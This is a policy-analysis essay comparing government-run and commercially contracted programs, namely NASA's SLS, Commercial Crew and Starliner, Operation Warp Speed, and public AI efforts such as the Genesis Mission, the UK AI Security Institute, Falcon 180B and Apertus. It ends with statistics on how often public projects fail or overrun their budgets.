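By then NASA had given up on the next version of the rocket, Block 1B, which would have had a more powerful upper stage and a new launch tower. According to *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*, the upper stage contract had grown from $962 million to nearly $2 billion. The tower's cost-plus contract grew even more, from $383 million in 2019 to almost $1.6 billion by February 2026, according to NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*. GAO reports that the tower was then about 80% built, but the contractor had installed only 3% of the cabling.

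Block 1B's official overrun was only 6.2% of its development cost, but NASA did not set a baseline for it until December 2023, after much of the cost growth had happened.

NASA now plans to use an upper stage that United Launch Alliance already makes for its own rocket, with fairly minor modifications. The next mission, Artemis III, will practice docking with commercial moon landers in Earth orbit. As of October, it was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). A landing is due in early 2028 and another late that year. SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers, and NASA will wait for tests before choosing between them, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). NASA has also asked companies how they would carry astronauts to the moon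 without SLS or Orion.

### Cargo flights and milestone payments

NASA tried a different approach in 2006 with Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), which helped companies develop vehicles to carry cargo to the space station. Each company agreed with NASA on a list of milestones, such as raising private money, passing a design review or firing an engine, and a fixed payment for each. The payment stayed the same if a milestone took longer or cost more than the company had expected, and NASA paid nothing for a milestone the company never reached.

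NASA first chose SpaceX, which had not yet put anything into orbit, and Rocketplane Kistler. Kistler could not raise enough private money and missed a milestone, so NASA ended the agreement in October 2007. It had paid Kistler about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and it used leftover money to replace the company with Orbital Sciences. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012, and Orbital's Cygnus followed in 2013. NASA had paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million for development, and both companies had also invested heavily themselves.

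The companies were attracted by the prospect of delivery contracts as well as the development money. NASA signed those contracts in December 2008, and they were worth $1.6 billion to SpaceX and $1.9 billion to Orbital. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy at the time and might not have survived without its contract.

### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 rocket to launch Dragon. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used the agency's standard cost model to estimate that the rocket would have cost $3.977 billion under NASA's own culture and $1.695 billion under a more commercial one (quoted in Cowing, *NASA Study*, 2011). SpaceX actually spent about $300 million, a figure that NASA checked.

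These numbers don't prove that NASA would have spent 13 times as much as SpaceX, though people often cite them as proof. The model's database contained no commercial projects, and its commercial estimate for SpaceX's rocket was more than five times too high, so its estimate for a NASA-built rocket may also be wrong. If the ratio between the two estimates is right but the amounts are not, NASA would have spent about $700 million. NASA staff later visited SpaceX to learn more, according to Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much*.

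Some saving seems very likely. SpaceX made most of its parts itself and used nearly the same engine on both stages of the rocket, which would have been hard in a program that had to spread work among existing contractors. Zapata notes in *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements* that NASA's own contribution to Falcon 9 was a few hundred million dollars.

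### Commercial Crew and the price of a seat

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russia's Soyuz, at up to $90 million each according to NASA's inspector general. NASA intended the Commercial Crew Program to replace those seats. In September 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing for its Starliner capsule and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for a new version of Dragon. Each contract covered development, test flights and up to six regular missions.

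NASA required the capsules to carry four astronauts, stay docked for about seven months, serve as a lifeboat and meet a limit on the risk of killing the crew. The companies decided how to meet those requirements. Dragon splashes down in the sea, for example, while Starliner lands on airbags in the desert. NASA kept the right to refuse certification if it wasn't satisfied that a capsule was safe.

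Boeing and SpaceX were both supposed to be ready by 2017. In the program's early years, Congress gave it less money than NASA had requested, and SpaceX had serious accidents, including the explosion of a Dragon capsule during a ground test in April 2019. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020, and NASA certified its system that November. By March 2026 SpaceX had flown 12 regular missions for NASA.

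In 2022 NASA bought five more SpaceX missions for about $1.44 billion, or roughly $287 million per mission and $72 million for each of the four seats. In 2019 NASA's inspector general had estimated the cost per seat at around $55 million for SpaceX and $90 million for Boeing. Inflation explains some of SpaceX's increase, but by 2022 NASA also had no other American company available. AVweb's *NASA Awards Five Additional Missions To SpaceX* put SpaceX's whole contract, including development, at nearly $5 billion for 14 missions.

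### Starliner

Boeing had the same kind of contract, a larger budget and far more experience, and it still has not delivered a certified spacecraft.

Starliner did not reach the station on its first uncrewed test in December 2019. The capsule had set its clock about 11 hours wrong, so its software fired thrusters at the wrong time and used too much fuel. During the flight, engineers found another software error that could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide after they separated. Boeing had tested the software in sections but not simulated the whole mission in one run. It repeated the flight at its own expense in 2022.

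Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew Starliner's first crewed mission in June 2024, which was planned to last eight to 14 days. Thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it temporarily lost some maneuverability. It was also leaking helium. NASA eventually brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025.

In February 2026, NASA released an independent team's report on the Starliner flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed Boeing for poor systems engineering and weak supervision of its subcontractors, and NASA for not knowing the spacecraft well enough. EarthSky's *NASA says it failed Starliner astronauts, blasts Boeing* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, included the agency's "limited-touch" approach to the contract among the root causes. But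 Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that he did not accept that commercial contracts are inherently risky.

In June, the NASA inspector general's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* similarly found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long history in spaceflight, and had accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA also did not use its limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulators. Isaacman has ordered NASA to rebuild its in-house engineering, after about 22% of the agency's civil servants left in 2025.

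The fixed price protected taxpayers from most of the overrun. Boeing has lost about $2 billion on Starliner, and The Space Review reports that the company was considering leaving the commercial space market. But the price wasn't completely fixed. In 2019 the inspector general found that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million extra, partly to keep it in the program. The 2026 audit questioned another $127.9 million, which NASA had paid for flights that may never happen.

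Having two suppliers saved the program. NASA's evaluators rated Boeing's proposal above SpaceX's in 2014, so if NASA had chosen only one company, it would probably have chosen Boeing and might still be buying seats from Russia. But having two suppliers helps only if the buyer is willing to do without one of them, and NASA's wish to keep both did some harm. Isaacman said that NASA had let this goal influence engineering decisions during and after the 2024 flight.

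Boeing and NASA plan another uncrewed Starliner flight as early as December 2026 and a crewed one by 2028, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). The crewed flight would leave about two years before the space station's planned retirement.

| | SLS | Crew Dragon | Starliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | Boeing and others | SpaceX | Boeing |
| Payment | Mostly cost-plus | Fixed price | Fixed price |
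| Target for service | End of 2016 | 2017 | 2017 |
| First flight with astronauts | April 2026 | May 2020 | June 2024 |
| Cost to NASA | $23.8 billion through 2025 | Nearly $5 billion for 14 missions | $4.2 billion as first awarded |
| Status in late 2026 | Two successful flights | Regular service | Not certified |

### Is the comparison fair?

A seat on Artemis II cost roughly $1 billion, 14 times the price of a seat on Dragon, but the comparison doesn't mean much. Orion goes a thousand times as far as Dragon, which flies about 400 kilometers up. It also has to withstand a much faster return to Earth and can't get its crew home within hours if something breaks. SLS can lift about nine times as much as the first Falcon 9.

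Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, allows a closer comparison. For years Congress required NASA to launch it on SLS. In 2021, after Congress relented, NASA bought a launch on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy for $178 million. The inspector general estimated that the SLS rocket alone would have cost about $2.2 billion. By choosing Falcon Heavy, NASA accepted a journey of five and a half years instead of less than three.

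The companies' private investment matters too. SpaceX could spend its own money on Falcon 9 because it expected to sell launches to satellite operators, which it went on to do. Private customers have bought nearly as many Dragon missions as governments have, according to *As NASA increasingly relies on commercial space, there are some troubling signs*. Only NASA has bought an SLS launch. NASA still uses traditional procurement for science missions with no commercial value, according to *In and Out*, a NASA comparison of spacecraft costs.

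NASA has since tried fixed prices on harder missions, with mixed results. The cost of its two contracts for astronaut landers has grown by only 6% and less than 1%, according to Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*. But tests that SpaceX's lander depends on are more than a year late, and as of May 2026 the company had not shown that it could transfer fuel between ships in orbit. In another program, which pays companies to deliver instruments to the moon, costs had risen by $208.2 million by 2024 and deliveries were at least 14 months late on average. Of the first four landers, one never reached the moon, two tipped over, and one landed upright and worked.

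Fixed prices seem to have controlled NASA's costs fairly well, even where the work was difficult, but they have done much less to keep programs on schedule. It is hard to tell how much of SLS's expense came from cost-plus contracts, because Congress also chose much of the design and the workforce. A fixed-price contract to build the same rocket from shuttle parts would probably have been expensive too, and companies might not have agreed to sign one.

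### Operation Warp Speed

The US government used similar methods, much faster, to get Covid-19 vaccines. It announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, as a partnership between the health and defense departments. The goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021. Developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer, according to HSToday.

Nobody knew which kind of vaccine would work. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), officials deliberately chose candidates that trigger immunity in different ways. They backed six, two of each type:

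- **Messenger RNA (mRNA)**, from Moderna and from Pfizer with BioNTech. The vaccine carries instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus.
- **Viral vectors**, from Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. A different, harmless virus delivers the instructions.
- **Proteins**, from Novavax and from Sanofi with GSK. The factory makes the piece of virus and the vaccine delivers it directly.

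The companies developed the vaccines and ran the trials, sometimes with government help. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in June 2020 that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, but did not say how. GAO found that the companies kept the traditional steps of development and saved time by overlapping them, such as by starting human trials before finishing animal studies in some cases.

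The government's money mattered most in manufacturing. Suppose a vaccine has a 50% chance of working, and a factory for it costs $500 million and takes six months to build. Building the factory before the trial results arrive would deliver the vaccine six months sooner, but waste $250 million on average. Few companies would take that risk, but in 2020 the American economy was losing more than $250 million every day. So the government paid for factories and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Groves had made much the same calculation about plutonium plants.

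The government paid vaccine makers in different ways. Moderna got nearly $1 billion for development and another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer turned down development money but accepted an advance order for 100 million doses, for which the government would pay $1.95 billion only if the FDA authorized the vaccine.

Operation Warp Speed had committed more than $10 billion to six vaccine candidates by late 2020, and its total budget grew to about $18 billion. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later. Both prevented about 95% of cases in large trials. The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022, but never authorized the other two.

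Manufacturing was slower than development. By the end of January 2021 companies had released about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the goal. Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor in Baltimore, contaminated millions of Johnson & Johnson doses, and congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine from the plant was wasted. The program could absorb the loss because it had six vaccine candidates and several factories.

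It is hard to know how much Operation Warp Speed accelerated the vaccines. Pfizer finished first without the program's development money, although its partner BioNTech had German government support. The trials also produced results quickly because so many volunteers were exposed to the virus. The government probably deserves the most credit for the number of doses available in early 2021, since companies would have built less capacity without guaranteed sales.

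### Decades of earlier research

Moderna could design its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 because scientists had already solved the hardest problems. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania, partly funded by federal grants, found a way to stop the immune system from attacking mRNA. Government scientists at the National Institutes of Health and their university partners had worked out how to hold the spike protein of a related coronavirus in the shape that best prepares the immune system to recognize it. Moderna, Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all used a version of that method. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had funded Moderna since 2013.

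Lalani and colleagues found in a 2023 BMJ paper that the US government spent at least $337 million before the pandemic on research that led directly to the mRNA vaccines, and about $31.6 billion after it began, mostly to buy doses. The earlier spending was only about 1% of the total, but Warp Speed could not have produced the same research results quickly. The $337 million excludes most of the funding for the basic biology behind the vaccines, and the billions that private investors put into mRNA companies before those companies had a product to sell.

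Even with plenty of public money and experienced companies, a vaccine program can fail if the science isn't ready, as the search for an HIV vaccine has so far. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since tried several technologies in large trials, but none has produced a vaccine good enough to license.

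## Governments building AI themselves, 2023 to 2026

No government is known to have trained an AI model that matched the best commercial ones. Since 2023 several have done parts of the job, such as buying chips, hiring researchers or training smaller models. Most of these efforts are unfinished, but they are more relevant to a government AI lab than rocket or vaccine programs are.

### The Genesis Mission

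President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The mission is meant to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2026) reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, wants the national laboratories to do this in half that time, and that the energy secretary compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

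Genesis applies AI to research and is not a frontier AI lab. The department is connecting its supercomputers, data and automated laboratories into one platform, and paying research teams to use AI on 26 challenges, from fusion power to nuclear cleanup. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that broadly supports the mission, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. IFP wants the department to choose fewer challenges and set numerical targets for them. Some already have such targets, including one to develop nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. The main goal is much harder to check, because there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity.

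It is too soon to call the mission a success or a failure. Most of the figures published so far describe money and participants. In July 2026 the department announced 278 projects involving 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 of its 17 national laboratories, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The largest, on AI and nuclear energy, will get $60 million over three years. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and put the first-year total at 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Gil said that these teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the award descriptions concern future work. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, will build a computer simulation of its fusion device. The small awards last six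 to nine months, so even the projects chosen in July should not finish before early 2027.

### Company models and public chips

The mission depends heavily on the companies that a government lab would have to match. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion by October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The commitments are in AI tools and computing credits, and the credits may cost the companies much less to provide than their list price. Nvidia and AMD also supply chips for the mission's supercomputers, so they have commercial reasons to help.

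The department relies on a company even for its own model. Arcee AI says in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) that it will lead the model's development, while government laboratories supply reviewed scientific material. "Open-weight" means that anyone may download the finished model. IFP thinks the department should generally build new models only where they add something, since companies are ahead in computing power, talent and money. Relying on companies may be a sensible way to do science, but it gives the department little practice at training frontier models.

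The department may soon have enough chips to train a large model. Argonne National Laboratory is installing Equinox, a computer with 10,000 Nvidia processors, and plans to follow it with the 100,000-processor Solstice. Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century* gives Solstice's speed as 5,000 exaflops, or 5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, though vendors usually quote speeds for less precise arithmetic than training needs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Solstice could do that much work in a little over two days even at a fiftieth of its advertised speed. But the department would have to give one team the whole machine, and many scientists will want to use it. Companies also have far more computing power than they did in 2023.

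### Where the Genesis money came from

Congress voted no money for Genesis when it began. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood argues that the Department of Energy relabeled existing spending. The first funding package, worth $320 million, included $79 million for a scientific computing program and $16 million for a fusion facility, both of which predate Genesis. Lockwood also believes that the $293 million for research teams came out of other offices' budgets, and that those offices then had to compete to get it back.

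IFP likewise says most of the money came from the department's regular budget, although a 2025 law had provided $150 million for civilian AI research. According to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation will fund the wider federal pledge of $5 billion, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027.

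In a Science article reposted on the forum Democratic Underground, every physicist interviewed expected their program to be squeezed to help pay for the government's AI work. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes cutting high energy physics research from $861 million to $710 million, and nuclear physics operations from $711 million to $591 million. The administration also requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, but an increase of only $116 million for all the department's science offices combined. If that total includes the new office, the others would lose about $1.1 billion.

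Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The budget figures show that the administration wanted to spend more on AI and less on some physics, but not which canceled grant paid for which AI project.

Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, and that a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson in November. He calls the mission a "decade-long endeavor", but a year after it began he was still lobbying for its next annual budget.

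### Recruiting for the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has had more success at hiring. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to a new AI taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. When Hogarth arrived that June, the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by 2025, with a budget of about £66 million a year.

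The institute attracted some senior people. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

The government relaxed its pay rules to hire them. The institute's job advertisements have offered a normal civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which at the top technical grade meant £68,770 plus £76,230, or £145,000 in total. This is very high for a British official, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. So the institute has had to rely on other attractions, such as public service, influence over policy and the chance to study several companies' models.

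The institute relies on companies to provide those models voluntarily, because British law does not let it demand access. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not let the institute test models before release, despite promises at an international summit the previous November. Access then improved, and by the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

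The institute has published a lot for its age. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which companies and other governments now use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. Its researchers helped run an experiment on political persuasion with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, which was published in *Science*.

This is good evidence that a state can quickly build a team able to judge frontier AI, the kind of in-house technical capacity the FBI lacked when SAIC was building the Virtual Case File. It is weaker evidence that a state could staff a lab that trains the models. Many safety researchers want to work in the public interest and may accept lower pay to do it, but a training lab also needs people who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and companies compete fiercely for them. The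 lab would need much more money too. OpenAI's chief executive has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, more than the institute's annual budget.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, three months after his appointment, according to AIP.

### Publicly funded models in Abu Dhabi and Switzerland

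Two publicly funded teams have trained large language models from scratch. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The Swiss federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the national supercomputing center in September 2025.

A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a model is

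C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For the larger version of Apertus, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴.

| | GPT-4 | Falcon 180B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2023 | September 2023 | September 2025 |
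| Parameters | Not published | 180 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | Not published | 3.5 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Operations | About 2 × 10²⁵ | About 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Falcon 180B was probably the strongest model that anyone could download when it came out. It scored about 70% on a common test of general knowledge, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 scored 86%. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. A state-owned lab with enough money had come within about a year of the best companies, but it then fell further behind. The largest model in its next main series, in 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the institute has since concentrated on small models that are cheap to run.

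Apertus was further behind at release. On general language tests it was about level with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released 14 months earlier, and it was weaker at mathematics and programming than the best open models of the time. It came out two and a half years after GPT-4 but used only about a third as much computing as Epoch estimates GPT-4 did. Neither Apertus nor Falcon 180B comes close to the leading models of late 2026.

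The Swiss team wanted a model that outsiders could inspect completely, not one that would win that race, so it published the training data and methods as well as the weights. It left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training and included text in more than 1,000 languages. Apertus did well by those aims. It also shows that a public team can run a training job on 4,096 chips, which is an engineering achievement, though much easier than being the first to do it.

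### How far the Chinese state runs its labs

China's best AI models come from companies rather than a government lab, even though the Communist Party has made AI a national priority and set a goal in 2017 of leading the world by 2030. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, whose profits paid for its early work. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a technology company with shareholders around the world. Moonshot raised its money mainly from private investors, including Alibaba.

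The Chinese state has its own laboratories, and one of them led for a time. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national governments support, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Few people used it. Tang Jie, who led the work, had already co-founded the company Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, another contributor, later founded Moonshot. The academy may have done more for Chinese AI by training people than through its own model, much as ICOT did for Japanese computing.

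A newer state laboratory in Shanghai has taken an approach similar to the Genesis Mission's. It built Intern-S1, a model for scientific research released in 2025, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of starting from scratch.

The state pays for part of the industry and sets limits on all of it. City governments subsidize computing power, and local state funds own shares in Zhipu. In January 2025 the national government helped set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and registration includes tests of whether the chatbots' answers are politically acceptable. Officials have also reportedly restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek employees.

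Officials sometimes try to influence technical choices as well. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and the model was delayed. The report relied on anonymous sources, but if it is accurate, DeepSeek could stop training on Huawei's chips when they didn't work, whereas NASA could not simply drop the shuttle parts that Congress wanted in the Space Launch System.

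The Chinese state funds, steers and censors frontier AI development but, as far as outsiders can tell, does not manage it day to day. Outsiders can't see everything, since many companies have internal party committees and officials can give instructions privately. Still, China's record offers little support for the idea that a state must run a lab itself to get near the frontier.

### Government stakes in AI companies

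In June 2026 President Trump began discussing government stakes in American AI companies and said he would meet "12 or 15 executives" about it. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), an article hostile to the idea, quotes a report that the 5% stake OpenAI had offered would be worth about $42.6 billion. That is about 35 times what the administration had requested for its AI and quantum office. But the government could use the stake to pay researchers or buy chips only by selling the shares or receiving dividends.

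A shareholder owns part of a company's value and can usually vote on a few matters, such as who sits on the board. Executives decide which model to train, whom to hire and when to release the model. With 5% of the votes, the government could not force any of those decisions, and it might not get the votes. When it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

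The government can also control a company without owning much of it. In June 2025 it approved the sale of US Steel to a Japanese company in return for a single "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI company might let officials block the release of a dangerous model, but they would still need people who could tell that it was dangerous.

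Even with a majority stake, the government would have to choose who manages the lab. If it kept the existing managers, the lab's performance would be little evidence of the state's ability to run one. If it replaced them, the researchers might leave for a competitor. Owning shares also gives the government a financial reason to regulate the company leniently.

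## How often programs fail, and how the choice of cases distorts the answer

Most of the programs described so far are famous because they achieved something remarkable or wasted a lot of money. They help explain how programs succeed and fail, but not how often, since people would have forgotten many of them if they had turned out differently. A base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a set of similar cases, has to come from records that include ordinary projects too. Several governments and researchers keep such records, and the failure rates they report range from zero to nine in ten, mostly because definitions of failure differ.

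### American weapon programs

In July 2026 GAO published its annual audit of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs, covering 104 programs on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. GAO used the Pentagon's own list of programs and internal cost reports, and sent questionnaires to program offices. Of the 72 programs with comparable cost data, 46 became more expensive in a single year, by a total of $122 billion, and 16 became cheaper, by a total of $47 billion.

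This does not mean that 64% of the programs overran. The auditors compared each program's estimated cost with the previous year's estimate instead of its original baseline, and costs also rise when the military decides to buy more. Part of the increase came from plans for additional aircraft carriers.

GAO's finding that major programs take just over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability also needs care. The 43 programs that had already delivered took 11 years. Another 17 had not delivered but had target dates, and were expected to take 12.4 years. The 12-year average therefore seems to rest largely on forecasts, which are probably too optimistic. It also leaves out six programs that had not yet set a new delivery date. Eight others had postponed important tests or decisions without similarly changing their delivery dates, and GAO expects the average to rise.

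The audit excludes classified programs and those of the Missile Defense Agency, which have no long-term baselines. It mostly covers programs that are still running, so it understates how many will eventually fail. During the audit, the Army canceled an armored vehicle, the Navy cut a planned class of 20 frigates to two, and the Air Force recommended canceling OCX. Those three are about 3% of the 104 programs. If 3% of programs ended this way every year, roughly 30% would do so within 12 years. One year's count is too small to establish the true rate, but even a low annual rate can add up to a high rate over a program's lifetime.

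### What counts as failure

NISTA (2026), which oversees major government projects in Britain, published ratings of how likely each project was to meet its objectives on time and within budget. Of 189 projects, 29 were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red, and 17 were exempt. The official definition of red, quoted in Highways Magazine, is that successful delivery "appears to be unachievable". NISTA says a red rating does not mean a project will fail, because officials may still be able to fix the project. Many of the ratings came from the officials in charge of the projects. NISTA substituted its own rating only where it had reviewed or supported a project in the previous six months.

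The projects that left the list are more informative. Of the 42 that left during the year, 26 reported meeting their objectives, seven closed early, and nine left for administrative reasons. So about a fifth of the projects that clearly ended did so early.

A list of current projects also overrepresents long ones. British military projects last 20 years on average, and projects to reform public services last about seven, so a typical military project appears in nearly three times as many annual reports. If long projects go wrong more often, the list will make the government look worse than a list of every project it starts would.

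Australia's figures look much better. The government was running 103 major digital projects this year (Pollock, *DTA*, 2026). Another 18 had closed since the previous report, and officials classed all of them as successful (Digital Transformation Agency, *How the Australian Government's digital projects are performing*, 2026). But 40% of the closed projects had spent less than half their budgets, in some cases because early work showed that the proposed solution was not viable. Stopping was probably the right decision, but Britain might have counted such a project as an early closure, so the two countries' success rates are not comparable.

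Independent researchers have found different failure rates. In *What makes software projects successful?*, Jørgensen (2018) summarized surveys of about 1,000 public and private software projects in Norway. Around 10% had failed, meaning the client canceled them or got little or no benefit. Another 30% to 40% had serious trouble with at least one of cost, time, quality, efficiency or benefits.

Projects that do well on one of these measures don't necessarily do well on the others. Jørgensen (2015), in *Suksess og fiasko i offentlige IKT-prosjekter*, a review for the Norwegian government, reports a correlation of only 0.2 between how well a project controlled its budget and how much benefit it delivered, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Overruns are the easiest kind of failure to measure, but they are weak evidence of whether a project was worth doing.

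### Why the average overrun misleads

Suppose ten projects each have a budget of $100 million. Nine finish 10% over budget and one finishes 400% over. The median overrun, the middle value, is 10%, but the mean is 49%, which matches none of the projects. A manager who expects 10% will be right about nine projects but may go bankrupt on the tenth, which accounts for $400 million of the $490 million total overrun.

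Real IT projects follow a similar pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average.

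In this sample, 495 projects, or about 11%, cost more than twice their estimates. The researchers found that these followed a power law. If X is a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, then among projects that at least double in cost,

P(X > x) = (x / 2)^(−1.3)

Setting x to 4 gives 0.41, so 41% of the projects that double in cost also quadruple. About 12% of them reach ten times the estimate, and 5% reach twenty times. The formula implies that the average project in the tail costs 8.7 times its estimate. On that basis, the 495 projects in the tail account for about half of the overall average of 1.8, and the other 4,182 for the rest.

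Because a few overruns are so extreme, the average depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27% in 1,471 projects, about a third of the 80% in the later study. The worst overrun in the later sample was on a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The median estimate was only $700,000, so these projects are a doubtful guide to programs that cost billions.

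*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers 1,355 larger IT projects, all public, with an average initial budget of $130 million. The typical project met its budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% exceeded their budgets by more than a quarter, and the typical overrun in that group was 130%. Each additional year of duration raised the average cost risk by 4.2 percentage points. Some of the data came from audit reports, and auditors tend to investigate projects already in trouble, so the true share of large overruns may be lower.

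Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that software costs have such a fat tail because trouble spreads between connected components. They simulated projects with 300 components, of which about half had no dependencies and one had 75. In each run, one component chosen at random went over budget, and so did everything connected to it, directly or through other components. Across 5,000 runs, total costs also had a fat tail. Because the researchers chose the pattern of connections and the possible size of the first overrun, the simulation shows only that their explanation could be right. That explanation does fit programs such as Future Combat Systems, where delays in one software package held up several others.

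Large construction projects go over budget more often than IT projects, but usually by less. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004) covers 258 projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. Nine out of ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and the researchers saw no improvement over 70 years. Jørgensen cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of road, railway, bridge and dam projects cost more than twice their original budgets, compared with about 20% of IT projects.

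### Does ownership matter?

Governments and companies take on different kinds of projects, so a simple comparison of their failure rates can mislead. Suppose hard projects fail 60% of the time and easy ones 20%, whoever runs them. If 80% of a government's projects are hard but only 25% of companies' projects are, the government will fail 52% of the time and the companies 30%, even though they are equally competent.

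A few studies have compared public and private projects of roughly the same kind:

| Type of project | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| IT, actual cost divided by estimate | Mean 2.1, median 1.0 | Mean 1.4, median 0.9 |
| Bridges and tunnels, average overrun | 23%, or 110% for state-owned companies | 34% |
| Space missions, average overrun | 90% (NASA) | 1.1% (SpaceX) |

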